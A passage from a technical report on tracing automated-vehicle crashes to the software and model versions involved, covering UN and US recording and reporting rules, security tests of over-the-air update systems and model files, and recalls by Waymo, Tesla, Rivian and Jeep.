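Both regulations require a DSSAD so that authorities can examine safety-relevant data (UN News, 2026). Annex 8 of Regulation No. 185 and Annex 6 of the global regulation contain the detailed requirements. The table draws mainly on GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, which summarises the April 2026 guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which describes an amendment on images. The right-hand column separates amendments from guidance and drafts.

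| Subject | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped events | Switching a feature on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, and fallback responses | Summary of the April 2026 guidance |
| Data around a trigger such as a collision | Vehicle motion and sensor information | Summary of the April 2026 guidance |
| Images | Mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it | Amendment agreed before adoption |
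| Place of storage | On or off the vehicle | Draft guidance on interpretation |
| Retrieval | An electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard | Draft guidance on interpretation |
| Software identifier | None mentioned | Summaries only, so the adopted annexes may contain one |

The images could help an investigator a great deal. At 40 km/h, a car covers about 78 metres in seven seconds, so in the invented case the recording would begin long before the first useful score, which came at 24 metres. The seven seconds after the trigger would show whether the car stopped or moved again. An investigator could also replay the images through an old and a new model, if the images were frequent enough and compression had not removed too much detail.

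A recording of a car's behaviour is hard to judge without knowing which software version the car was running. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of the draft rules by the British consultancy TRL, explains that the data let regulators compare how the system behaved with how it should have behaved. If a car brakes 6 metres from a pedestrian, that could be a malfunction caused by a broken component under settings release S-291, but under S-317 it could be the expected result of a bad decision by the company.

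It is uncertain whether the adopted annexes contain a software-identifier clause like the one in Regulation No. 157. If they do, DSSAD records can be linked to at least the approved software. If they don't, the investigator has to take the time from the DSSAD and ask the company what software the car was running at that time. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* records that Sweden asked in January 2026 whether the older lane-keeping rules would be brought into line with the newer ones. Any such revision should keep the software clause in Regulation No. 157.

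CLEPA, the association of European car suppliers, praises the UN framework as strictly technology-neutral in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). This neutrality helps the rules keep up with new designs, but it may also mean that they require nothing specific to a trained model, such as its weights or thresholds.

### Disputes over near misses, objects and access

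According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision in November 2025, and carmakers and suppliers submitted a joint position paper on it. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. Such a trigger could save data from near misses as well as crashes.

In the invented case, a recorder triggered when the time to collision falls below one second would have distinguished the two thresholds. With the old threshold of 0.55, the car starts to brake at 18 metres, when the time to collision is 1.6 seconds, and it stops without that time falling below one second. With 0.65, the car is still at full speed at 11 metres, where the time to collision falls below one second. The recorder would therefore save every late stop, even if the pedestrian was unhurt, and the company might notice the pattern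 before anyone was injured.

The drawback is the number of recordings. A car in a crowded street could come within a second of many cyclists and pedestrians each day without real danger, and each recording would contain images of people who had done nothing unusual. A low limit would save storage and protect privacy but miss more useful cases. By March 2026 the UN group was discussing near misses in a second phase of work, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group still needed to clarify the concepts and what they would contribute to safety.

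Object data caused another debate. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a proposal on "detected objects" and the precision of recorded data, which the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom submitted in February 2026. The group approved definitions at its session that month.

The definition matters because software can give an object a score without acting on it. At 18 metres, the model in the invented case gave the pedestrian a score of 0.58. If the recorder lists only objects that score above the braking threshold, it would include the pedestrian under the old threshold but not under the new one. An investigator might then wrongly conclude that the camera or the model had failed completely. Recording the score as well as the object would prevent this mistake, and the mandatory images provide a separate check on whether anyone was there.

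In February, the group also agreed on wording for power and communication failures but left fire-resistant storage unresolved, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). Storing data away from the vehicle would protect it from fire, but could leave the evidence with the company under investigation.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a draft under which data from the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) must be readily available wherever the company stores them. The car's display would show when someone had switched a feature on or off, but data protection rules could restrict access to the exact times. An owner might therefore be able to confirm that the system had switched off, but not whether it did so before or after a crash.

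Access to the rest depends on national law. Earlier guidance, as summarised in IGARR's *United Nations new regulation for emergency lane keeping system* (2025), recommends that manufacturers promptly give the data to authorised bodies in a standard, machine-readable format. That would help police or a safety board more than an injured pedestrian, who may have to go through a court to get the data.

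The rules for EDRs also differ between regions. EU law gives national authorities access to EDR data only for accident research and analysis. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives ownership of the data to the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else generally needs that person's consent or a court order, with exceptions such as federal safety investigations.

Manufacturers will have to prepare for the 2026 rules before governments agree on how to interpret them. The World Forum may vote on the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, two months after the rules take effect. Some countries wanted to finish the guidance sooner, while others feared a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

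### Monitoring and reporting after sale

The 2026 rules also require manufacturers to monitor their automated vehicles in use and report on their safety. The rules rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and this monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A regulator may therefore depend heavily on the company's reports to judge whether an updated model is still safe enough. The title of a February 2026 French paper on the guidance describes data storage and in-service monitoring as "not 'if applicable'", evidently because France wanted to prevent manufacturers from treating them as optional.

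Monitoring reports would be much more useful if they separated results by software version. Suppose a release doubles the rate of late braking and is active for two weeks of a 13-week quarter. The quarterly total would rise by only about 15 per cent, which could easily look like a seasonal change, whereas a breakdown by version would reveal the doubling. The published summaries of the UN rules describe a reporting framework but do not mention such a breakdown.

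The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires data recording and in-service reporting. It leaves lane-keeping systems to UN Regulation No. 157, according to the text on EUR-Lex. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the 2022 regulation in March 2026 but did not change the recording and reporting duties. The amendment mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. These requirements prepare for lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for cars with this feature.

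Automated valet parking can make the cause of a crash harder to trace, because the car may rely on cameras and other sensors in the garage. If a garage camera misses a child behind a pillar, an investigator needs to know what software both the garage and the car were running. The European Commission's amendment makes the manufacturer solely responsible for meeting the new requirements, even when another company operates the system. It also requires information from outside the car to be available, compatible and secure. It doesn't add a duty to record the version of the garage's software, so the manufacturer should require this in its contract with the operator.

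China's mandatory standard for DSSADs, GB 44497-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. The industry ministry is preparing wider national standards that build on the global regulation, with more detailed requirements for cars that can drive themselves under certain conditions, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). If a recorder's entry gave the same version number as one of China's required update filings, officials could match the two without asking the manufacturer.

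### Crash reports in the United States

NHTSA collects crash reports under its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Under the version in force since June 2025, a company must report certain crashes within five days of learning about them. This deadline applies if the system was active within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash meets certain conditions, such as a death, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian. Companies can include less serious crashes involving automated driving systems in a monthly report.

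The report form has fields for the software version and the date, time and place of the crash. NHTSA can therefore group crashes by version and check whether a new release has been involved in more crashes than the previous one, without first asking each company for its update records.

The company enters the version itself, and the order doesn't require a hash or a copy of the car's configuration manifest. In the invented case, if the company entered "4.8.1", the firmware version on the owner's screen, reports of crashes before and after S-317 would show the same version. The order would not cover that case at all if the driver was steering and only automatic emergency braking intervened, because automatic emergency braking is not Level 2 assistance.

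The order has let companies claim confidentiality for the software version, for whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and for the written account of the crash. NHTSA then removes these details from the published data. An outside researcher would therefore have no way to tell whether two robotaxi crashes on the same street involved the same faulty model. A company may have legitimate reasons to hide technical details in its account, but a version label reveals little by itself. NHTSA could replace the label with a random code that stays the same for each version, so that researchers could group crashes without learning the company's release names.

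The reporting requirements have become lighter. In 2026 NHTSA asked the government's budget office for a three-year renewal of its authority to collect the reports, with changes meant to reduce the reporting burden and focus on safety-critical information. An earlier notice in March drew 14 comments. Shorter reports could still serve investigators well if they kept the one line that gives the software version.

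### From the crash to the model

| Link | What the rules secure | What depends on the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| From the crash to its date and time | A time-stamped entry in vehicles with a DSSAD | The time of a crash in a car that has only an EDR |
| From that time to the approved software | The R157SWIN or software versions, for automated lane-keeping | The same link for other automated driving, unless the 2026 annexes require it |
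| From the approved software to the exact model | Integrity data in the company's update register | Proof that this car had loaded this file |
| From the model to its thresholds and switches | A record of relevant parameters in approved systems | The choice of relevant parameters, and a record of remote switches |
| From the crash to a public software version | A US report to NHTSA | Whether the company claims confidentiality |

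If a robotaxi under Regulation No. 185 had been running S-317, the investigator should be able to get the time of the crash from its DSSAD and see the pedestrian in the images, but would still need the company's own records to prove that the new threshold was active.

The recorder could close this gap by saving the hash of the active configuration manifest with every entry. The hashes for 10,000 entries would take up only 320 kilobytes. The investigator could then check the company's copy of the manifest against the hash from the car.

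## What attack tests and prototypes have shown

The UN rules let manufacturers choose how to protect their updates and logs, so security depends largely on how well their designs work in practice. Researchers have tested some designs by attacking an update system on a laboratory bench, timing prototypes, and altering model files on a virtual phone.

### Attacks on Uptane's example code

In *Systematic threat assessment and security testing of automotive over-the-air (OTA) updates*, Mahmood, Nguyen and Shaikh (2022) of Coventry University attacked Uptane's reference implementation, the example code that shows how the design works. One laptop hosted the update servers, and two Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers) acted as the car's ECUs. A second laptop carried out the attacks through an ordinary network switch.

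The researchers first drew a diagram of the data flowing between these parts and ran it through a threat-modelling program, which listed 53 possible threats. They then drew attack trees for a selection of these threats and for some attacks known from earlier research. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. Some branches are alternatives, while others must all be completed, sometimes in a fixed order. For example, the tree for stealing software had one branch for each of Uptane's two repositories, each with three steps. The researchers' own program turned the routes through the trees into 15 tests.

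| Attack | Tests | Did it succeed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download software without permission | 1 | Yes | Implementation: no access control |
| Read the traffic between servers and car | 1 | Yes | Implementation: no encryption |
| Flood a server or the Primary ECU with requests | 4 | Yes | Implementation: no protection against floods |
| Send malicious software using the keys of both repositories | 1 | Yes | Design: no defence once an attacker has both sets |
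| Send malicious software through one repository, with or without its keys | 4 | No | |
| Add excess data to a file | 2 | No | |
| Send out-of-date metadata (rollback) | 1 | No | |
| Substitute an old file (mixing versions) | 1 | No | |

A manufacturer could fix most of the weaknesses behind the seven successful attacks without changing Uptane's design. *Systematic Threat Assessment and Security Testing of Automotive Over-The-Air Updates* (Mahmood, 2021), the doctoral thesis behind the study, has a chapter on countermeasures. Some of the faults were simple omissions. For example, when the time server stopped responding, the Primary waited indefinitely because the code set no time limit. A stalled update could leave a gap in an audit log because the car would record neither a success nor a failure, so the car should log the start of each attempt as well as its result.

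Unlike the other attacks, the attack with both sets of keys is a risk that Uptane's design accepts. The Primary downloaded the malicious file, displayed a message calling it "trustworthy" and passed it to the other ECU. A log of these checks would have looked like that of a normal update, so an investigator would need other evidence that the keys were stolen.

The successful defences against rollback and mixed-version attacks are weaker evidence than they appear, because the attackers could change files on both servers but did not have the signing keys. The old file failed verification because its hash didn't match the current metadata. None of the 15 tests covered a more capable attacker who uses the Director's keys to make a vehicle install a harmful mixture of genuine files.

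Mahmood and colleagues also excluded six repudiation threats, in which someone could deny that a server or ECU had written certain data, because these threats could not disrupt an update by themselves. That is reasonable for a study of update security, but repudiation matters a great deal for an audit log. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a manufacturer could later deny having sent a release such as S-317.

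*A formal framework for security testing of automotive over-the-air update systems* (Kirk, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) later presented a more mathematical approach to this kind of testing. One of the researchers worked at the engineering company Applus IDIADA.

### Faults in the design

Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, examined Uptane's design instead of a particular program. They combined two tools to search a mathematical model of Uptane for sequences of steps that break its security rules, including cases in which an attacker had stolen several keys. According to *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates*, the search found all five known vulnerabilities and six new ones. The Uptane standards body acknowledged the findings and suggested changes to the specification.

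This need not contradict Boureanu's proof of security properties of Uptane 2.0, because a proof covers only the properties and attackers its author includes. But it does mean a manufacturer could carefully follow an older version of the specification and still build in a flaw. An investigator who suspects a forged update should therefore find out which version of Uptane the car's software follows.

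Design analysis and bench tests tend to find different faults. A model of Uptane's messages would probably not reveal the missing time limit in the Coventry code, while a bench test could easily miss an attack that needs an unusual combination of stolen keys.

### Delivering updates to many cars

Slow delivery leaves a fleet running a mixture of versions for longer, which makes an investigator's work harder. In *ScalOTA*, Shoker, Alves and Esteves-Verissimo (2023) cite research suggesting that an update of more than a gigabyte can take a week over a mobile network. A car may be switched on for only an hour a day, often at rush hour, and about 20 cars downloading at once can use up the capacity of one mobile cell.

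ScalOTA would store copies of updates at charging stations and send them to cars by cable. The manufacturer would still send the signed instructions over the mobile network, and the car would check each file's hash against them. A station could therefore delay an update but could not substitute its own software.

Without using any vehicles, Shoker and colleagues tested a prototype on Emulab, a shared research facility where they could set the speed and delay of each connection. The simulated mobile link carried 5 megabits a second, and the simulated cable from the station to the car carried 100. When the station already had the files, downloading 100 megabytes from it took about a fifth as long as over the mobile link.

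This improvement is useful, but it is smaller than the reduction of "up to an order of magnitude" in the paper's abstract and smaller than the link speeds alone would suggest. Transferring 100 megabytes takes at least 160 seconds at 5 megabits a second, compared with 8 seconds at 100 megabits a second. A fifth of 160 is 32 seconds, so the car must have spent most of its time at the station on something other than the transfer, perhaps checking signatures. If the station had to fetch the files first, its own 10-megabit connection would limit the improvement to roughly a factor of two.

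The experiment provides less evidence about large fleets. The researchers had trouble running hundreds of copies of the system, so they calculated the savings in mobile data instead of measuring them. The signed instructions took up less than 100 kilobytes, so sending a 100-megabyte update over the cable would save about 99.9 per cent of the mobile data. This calculation is simple and probably sound, but it does not show how the manufacturer's servers would perform with a million cars.

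If another company operated the stations, an investigator could also use its records to confirm that a particular car had downloaded a file at a particular time, though not that the car had installed it.

### What logging costs

*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that detailed logging makes an automated vehicle less safe, because it uses computing power that the vehicle also needs for driving. This is a serious concern for a log of everything the sensors and software do. A record of software changes uses much less computing power, as the few entries for S-317 in the invented case suggest.

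Andreica and colleagues measured the 4G connection between a real Android head unit (the computer behind a car's dashboard screen) and a cloud server. Sending a single byte took about 0.107 seconds. Larger blocks of data uploaded at 1.12 to 2.96 megabits per second. The head unit was in a laboratory, so the connection might be worse in a moving car.

These measurements help separate the records a car can send immediately from those it should keep until later. A log's 32-byte root hash should take little longer to send than the single byte, so depositing one after every configuration change looks practical. At the highest measured speed, the 30 megabytes of internal messages that Feng and colleagues recorded in half a minute would take about 80 seconds to upload, while uncompressed video from one camera over the same period would take nearly four hours. The car therefore needs to protect its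 images locally, even if it uploads the log immediately.

Computers can also lose log entries when they are busy. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing tamper-evident systems slow computers down and lose a lot of data under heavy load. The paper's system, Nitro, reduces this overhead by redesigning the cryptography together with the rest of the logging process. Nitro is for general-purpose computers, but data loss could be a worse problem in a car if the driving software is busiest just before a crash. A manufacturer should test its log under that load and give software changes priority over routine messages. For smaller devices, *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) combines Merkle trees with limits on how quickly the system takes in data. Its benchmarks were repeated, but not run in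 vehicles.

The available prototypes differ greatly in how much they have shown:

| System | Where it ran | Measured result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scudo, by Moore and colleagues | Toradex computers and servers | 0.21 seconds added to an update; metadata about 0.5 per cent of the download | Performance in a car |
| Attack reports, by Andreica and colleagues | Head unit, cloud server and simulated blockchain | 0.107-second delay; up to 2.96 megabits a second | Performance on a live blockchain |
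| Merkle-tree log, by Crosby and Wallach | One processor core | 1,750 signed events a second | Performance on an ECU |
| Update screening, by Puppala | Simulation with synthetic data | 44 milliseconds for each decision | Accuracy on real devices |
| FuSeCar, by Trabucco and colleagues | Design only | None | All running costs |
| Black box, by Falco and Siegel | Design only | None | All running costs |

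Puppala's system decides whether to allow an update by looking for suspicious behaviour in the device that requests it. It still caught 84 per cent of intrusions when an attacker controlled a fifth of the participating devices. These figures need particular caution because Puppala generated both the normal behaviour and the intrusions, and states that the results do not establish how the system would perform in the field.

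In the FuSeCar design, a car has to ask more than a third of the witnesses for their latest timestamp, which means at least four out of ten. At the measured 0.107 seconds each, four requests in a row would take less than half a second. That is acceptable for a parked car, but this rough estimate leaves out the time needed to check signatures and decrypt the update.

*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) includes the traffic auditors create in its evaluation of a public log for ordinary software updates. For a log of a million entries, each consistency proof is 672 bytes, so an auditor who checked the log every hour would download about 16 kilobytes of proofs a day. Reading the release entries and test reports would take far more effort than downloading the proofs.

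### Altered model files on phones

Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, examined 1,137 model artefacts from Apple's phones, tablets, computers and television boxes. Eleven carried a setting that lets the device retrain them, but these were copies of only three models. In the code they inspected, the researchers found no hash or signature check of a model's weights at the time of use. The protection they found was a seal on the operating system's storage, which the device verifies when it starts.

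The researchers then changed model weights on a virtual iPhone they had jailbroken, meaning they had removed Apple's restrictions on altering the system. One model chooses between grouping events and showing the most recent one. After the researchers overwrote 16 bytes of its weights, seven of eight test inputs produced the opposite choice, and the eighth produced a tie.

The researchers replaced nearly 8 per cent of the weights file, which is only 208 bytes long. The same share of the 28-megabyte model on Zhu and colleagues' shuttle would be more than 2 megabytes. But a large model isn't necessarily safe from small edits. In a second test, the researchers reversed the signs of 64 bytes in another model's final layer, which flipped its answer for every test input.

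The attack also required a jailbroken iPhone, because on a normal one even someone with full privileges could read the sealed models but not change them. Restarting the jailbroken phone restored the seal and the models' original answers, although an attacker who controlled the start-up process could make a change last. The researchers called the models directly, so they did not observe the phone acting on a wrong answer. They also did not show an attack through the retraining feature. Corrupting the files that describe which layers the device can retrain did not change the models' answers.

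Apple's filter for US English text messages closely resembles the invented braking case. It keeps its decision thresholds in a file separate from the model, and it treats a message as an ordinary transaction if its promotional score is below 0.85. Agyemang and colleagues did not test an altered threshold, but anyone who could change that file could change the filter's decisions without changing the model. Apple can also deliver variants of a model separately from the operating system, so the system's version number may not identify the model in use.

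Cars, like phones, need to check files when they use them, because a car that verifies its storage only at start-up could miss later changes. Agyemang and colleagues conclude that hashing each file on loading would have caught all their edits with little overhead, which supports the Coalition for Secure AI's advice. It is less certain that the attack itself would succeed on a car, which may have different storage, a different start-up process and much larger models.

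The test vehicle in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* used periodic hashing, which is better than a single check at start-up, but an attacker might change a file and restore it between checks. A good test on vehicle hardware would alter the weights, thresholds and calibration separately, at three times: before start-up, just before loading and while the model is running. It would record whether the car detected each change, how it responded and whether the log identified the altered file.

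### How far the results reach

The evidence is strongest for basic checks. Uptane's example code rejected altered files when the attacker lacked one of the required sets of keys, and the measurements suggest that a small log of software changes would add little overhead. The evidence is much weaker for whole vehicles. The Coventry bench had two ECUs, while a car may have a hundred from many suppliers. Logging prototypes for miniature self-driving cars and recorded driving data don't reproduce a manufacturer's fleet, servers and staff.

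Outsiders have few opportunities to test the systems that manufacturers use. Red Balloon Security originally wanted competitors to attack Uptane in a hacking contest at DEF CON in 2024. *Hacking Secure Software Update Systems* explains that the company found no well-supported public version, so it based its challenges on the older TUF design. Manufacturers and approval authorities may have run better tests privately, but outsiders cannot judge the results. The Coventry results are several years old, and a carmaker's own code may have fixed the faults in the example or introduced new ones.

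### The missing reconstruction trial

None of these tests measured whether an investigator could use the records to explain a crash. Feng and colleagues came closest by tracing simulated accidents to particular settings, but they had the complete driving software and could rerun each accident as often as they liked. An outside investigator would start with a damaged car and whatever the company handed over.

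A trial could test this directly:

1. The organisers stage 40 incidents. Most use real vehicle computers with recorded or simulated scenes. A few use cars and dummies on a test track, so that the trial includes power cuts, lost signals and damaged storage.
2. Before most of the incidents, the organisers secretly change the software. They might raise a threshold, retrain a model, switch a feature remotely or use a workshop tool that bypasses the log. In ten incidents they leave the software alone and create another cause, such as a dirty camera.
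3. In some incidents they also tamper with the evidence by deleting entries, changing a clock or rewriting the company's log with its real signing key.
4. Two teams investigate each incident separately. One gets only the records that current rules require. The other also gets the car's configuration manifests and a tamper-evident log whose roots an outside party holds. The teams swap roles between incidents, so that a more skilled team does not favour one set of records.
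5. Each team reports what the car was running, what had changed and when, who approved the change, whether the previous version would have acted differently, and whether anyone had altered the records. The organisers compare the reports with sealed answers.

The organisers should let teams answer "cannot tell" and should penalise a confident wrong answer more heavily. Otherwise, the trial would reward teams for blaming the latest update every time. The organisers should also record how many hours each investigation takes and how often a team has to ask the company for help. Engineers could play the company's staff, following instructions to cooperate fully in some incidents and to give late or vague answers in others.

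Forty incidents would be enough to detect a large benefit. If teams with the current records found the right cause half the time and teams with the fuller records found it 80 per cent of the time, the trial would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, assuming the results are independent. A smaller benefit would need more incidents. The organisers could publish the logs and answers afterwards so that other researchers could test new kinds of record on the same incidents.

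## What recalls and failed updates show

The main public source of evidence from cars on public roads in the United States is the report a manufacturer must send NHTSA when it recalls vehicles. The report gives the number of vehicles, the defect, how the company discovered it and the repair. The company usually writes it after deciding what went wrong.

### Waymo's freeway recalls

In June 2026, Waymo filed a recall of 3,871 robotaxis after some had driven into freeway construction zones. According to the amended NHTSA filing, dated 2 July, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the way it tracked and responded to planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, and Waymo restricted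 freeway driving again. One passenger described a car speeding through a construction zone with police chasing it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and finished on 29 June, 79 days after the first incident. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last car was updated. It may have returned only updated cars, but the filing doesn't confirm this. An outsider investigating a freeway crash on 26 June would need a record of which software the car was running.

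Waymo's new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Each change could have been made with a retrained model, a new threshold or ordinary code. Slowing down when a car "may" be in a construction zone sounds like a threshold, but Waymo gave no number. It also left the fields for the cause and the part number blank and did not name the faulty or corrected release. The same update changed how cars respond to emergency vehicles, and Waymo expanded help from remote staff at about the same time. If incidents later fell, it would therefore be unclear which change was responsible.

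The filing also changed. In the version dated 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only in general terms and promised to update the report after deployment. The July version gives 16 June as the start of the rollout, a day before the date on the earlier version. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the agency's letter acknowledging the recall, gives 12 June as the date of Waymo's report. As with any other log, a reader needs every version to establish what the regulator knew by a given day.

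The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another car drove onto the shoulder, trying to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. In mid-November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* (Hogan) reports that Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide on 18 November and filed a recall the next day. Waymo announced the recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles, while it was still working on the repair.

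The incident counts are not enough to establish whether the June repair failed. The June filing lists 13 incidents in 38 days, and the autumn count is 11 in 40 days. But the June filing also mentions "other events" without counting them, and Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. The fleet had grown by the autumn, and its freeway mileage is not public for either period. Waymo attributes the autumn incidents to unusual circumstances, which the repair may never have covered, or a later release may have undone part of the repair. A list giving the software version in each incident would help to separate these explanations.

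Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over how its cars respond to police officers and others directing traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a car was obeying an officer when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed the update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. Rivers understands that this recall also covers the whole fleet of 4,488.

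### Repairs that can be tied to a change

Waymo's December 2025 recall over school buses is much easier to trace. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and identifies the affected software by date, starting with the release of 20 August 2025 and ending before the release of 5 November. Some cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on too early.

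Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking the bus, and the existing feature then made the car drive on. If the feature's code had not changed, comparing only that code across the two releases would have shown no difference. An investigator would need the whole manifest, because the fault came from combining the feature with the new prediction method.

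Waymo released the August software gradually and had deployed it widely by mid-September. The first known incident came on 22 September. In October Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. A safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October. Waymo began installing it on 5 November and finished on all the affected cars on 17 November, 56 days after the first known incident. There were no collisions, but Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November.

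A fault this rare could easily get through a staged release. According to NHTSA, Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week at the time, so twelve citations in just over seven weeks is roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. A trial of 100,000 miles would have had about an 8 per cent chance of producing a citation. Incidents without a citation must have been more common, and the first known incident was one of these, so close monitoring would have improved the odds of catching the fault.

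Waymo's other recall filings vary in how much they connect a repair to a change. The filing for the 2024 recall over the utility pole mentioned both a software release and a map update. The May 2026 recall over flooded roads didn't need a new software release at first. On 20 April, an empty robotaxi detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. Waymo responded that day by using weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

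| Waymo recall | Vehicles | Affected version | First known incident | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Releases from 20 August 2025 to just before 5 November | 22 September 2025 | 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Any before the operating changes of 20 April | 20 April 2026 | Interim limits the same day |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | No release named | 11 April 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
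| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No release named in press accounts | October 2026 | None when announced; cars kept off freeways |
| Police directions, November 2026 | Apparently 4,488 | No release named in press accounts | Date not reported | Completed 6 November 2026 |

The flood case shows that a software version alone does not record where a robotaxi was allowed to drive. A robotaxi could have had the same driving software on 19 and 21 April but been allowed on different roads. The software would still have responded badly to deep water, but the car was less likely to encounter any. A robotaxi's configuration manifest should therefore include its operating limits as well as its maps. NHTSA did not accept the limits as a complete fix and told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the remedy.

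In July 2026, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also recalled its driving software over smoke. Smoke and flood water are uncommon enough that a company could test a release for many miles without encountering either.

### Whether the school bus repair worked

The school bus filing gives an unusually clear account of the cause but doesn't establish whether the repair worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

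NHTSA also had trouble following the repair. On 24 November 2025, the agency emailed Waymo to ask whether it had implemented a suitable fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo had finished installing one a week earlier.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair was supposedly complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That sounds damning, but the two periods were very different in length. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA opened the query about 50 weeks after that. Suppose the faulty software caused one incident a week and the repair prevented 80 per cent of them. There would then be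 nine incidents before the repair and ten after it. (This ignores school holidays and the growth of the fleet.)

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA's document marks the total number of incidents as confidential, so the query can't be judged from the public figures. Waymo says, in a statement quoted by the same small news site, that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. If so, a later release may have helped more than the recall remedy did, but outsiders don't know which release that was or what it changed.

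### When the update causes the fault

Tesla released version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version of its driver-assistance software, on 23 October 2021. Drivers soon reported false collision warnings, and some cars braked for no reason. Tesla withdrew the release, returned cars to version 10.2 and sent out a corrected version, 10.3.1, on 25 October. Four days later it filed a recall for 11,704 cars, all but 17 of which already had the correction. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

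Tesla found that two chips in the driving computer had stopped communicating properly. This made the output of the neural networks inconsistent, so the car could misjudge the speed of other vehicles. A model can therefore start to perform badly even if nobody has retrained it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said at the time that the company could not test every hardware configuration internally. That is a good reason to release updates in stages, though the first owners to receive an update then do some of the testing on public roads.

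In this case, staging limited the fault to owners in the test programme, and the rollback quickly restored the earlier version. But one car could have run versions 10.2, 10.3, 10.2 again and 10.3.1 within roughly two days, so a crash report with only the date could not identify which version the car was running.

In November 2023, Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, sent out the wrong build of software release 2023.42, with the wrong security certificates, and the infotainment system stopped working in the cars that installed it. Drivers could lose both the central screen and the display behind the steering wheel, although the cars could still drive. Rivian cancelled the update after it had affected about 3 per cent of its vehicles, which would be about 1,800 of the roughly 60,000 delivered by then.

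Staging, or at least a quick cancellation, limited the damage. The check before release failed because Rivian sent a different build from the one it had tested with its beta group. A release entry with the tested file's hash could have prevented this if the update server had refused to send any file with a different hash. Restarting the system did not help, and Rivian's head of software warned that some cars might need physical repairs. Two storage slots and an automatic return to the old version are meant to let a system recover from a bad update, but either the infotainment system lacked them or they did not work.

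The Jeep failure was more dangerous because some vehicles lost power while moving. Jeep's parent company, Stellantis, had sent an update to Wrangler plug-in hybrids over a weekend in October 2025, and owners described breakdowns on highways. The cars had generally installed the update and driven away normally, so they would probably have passed a health check at the first start.

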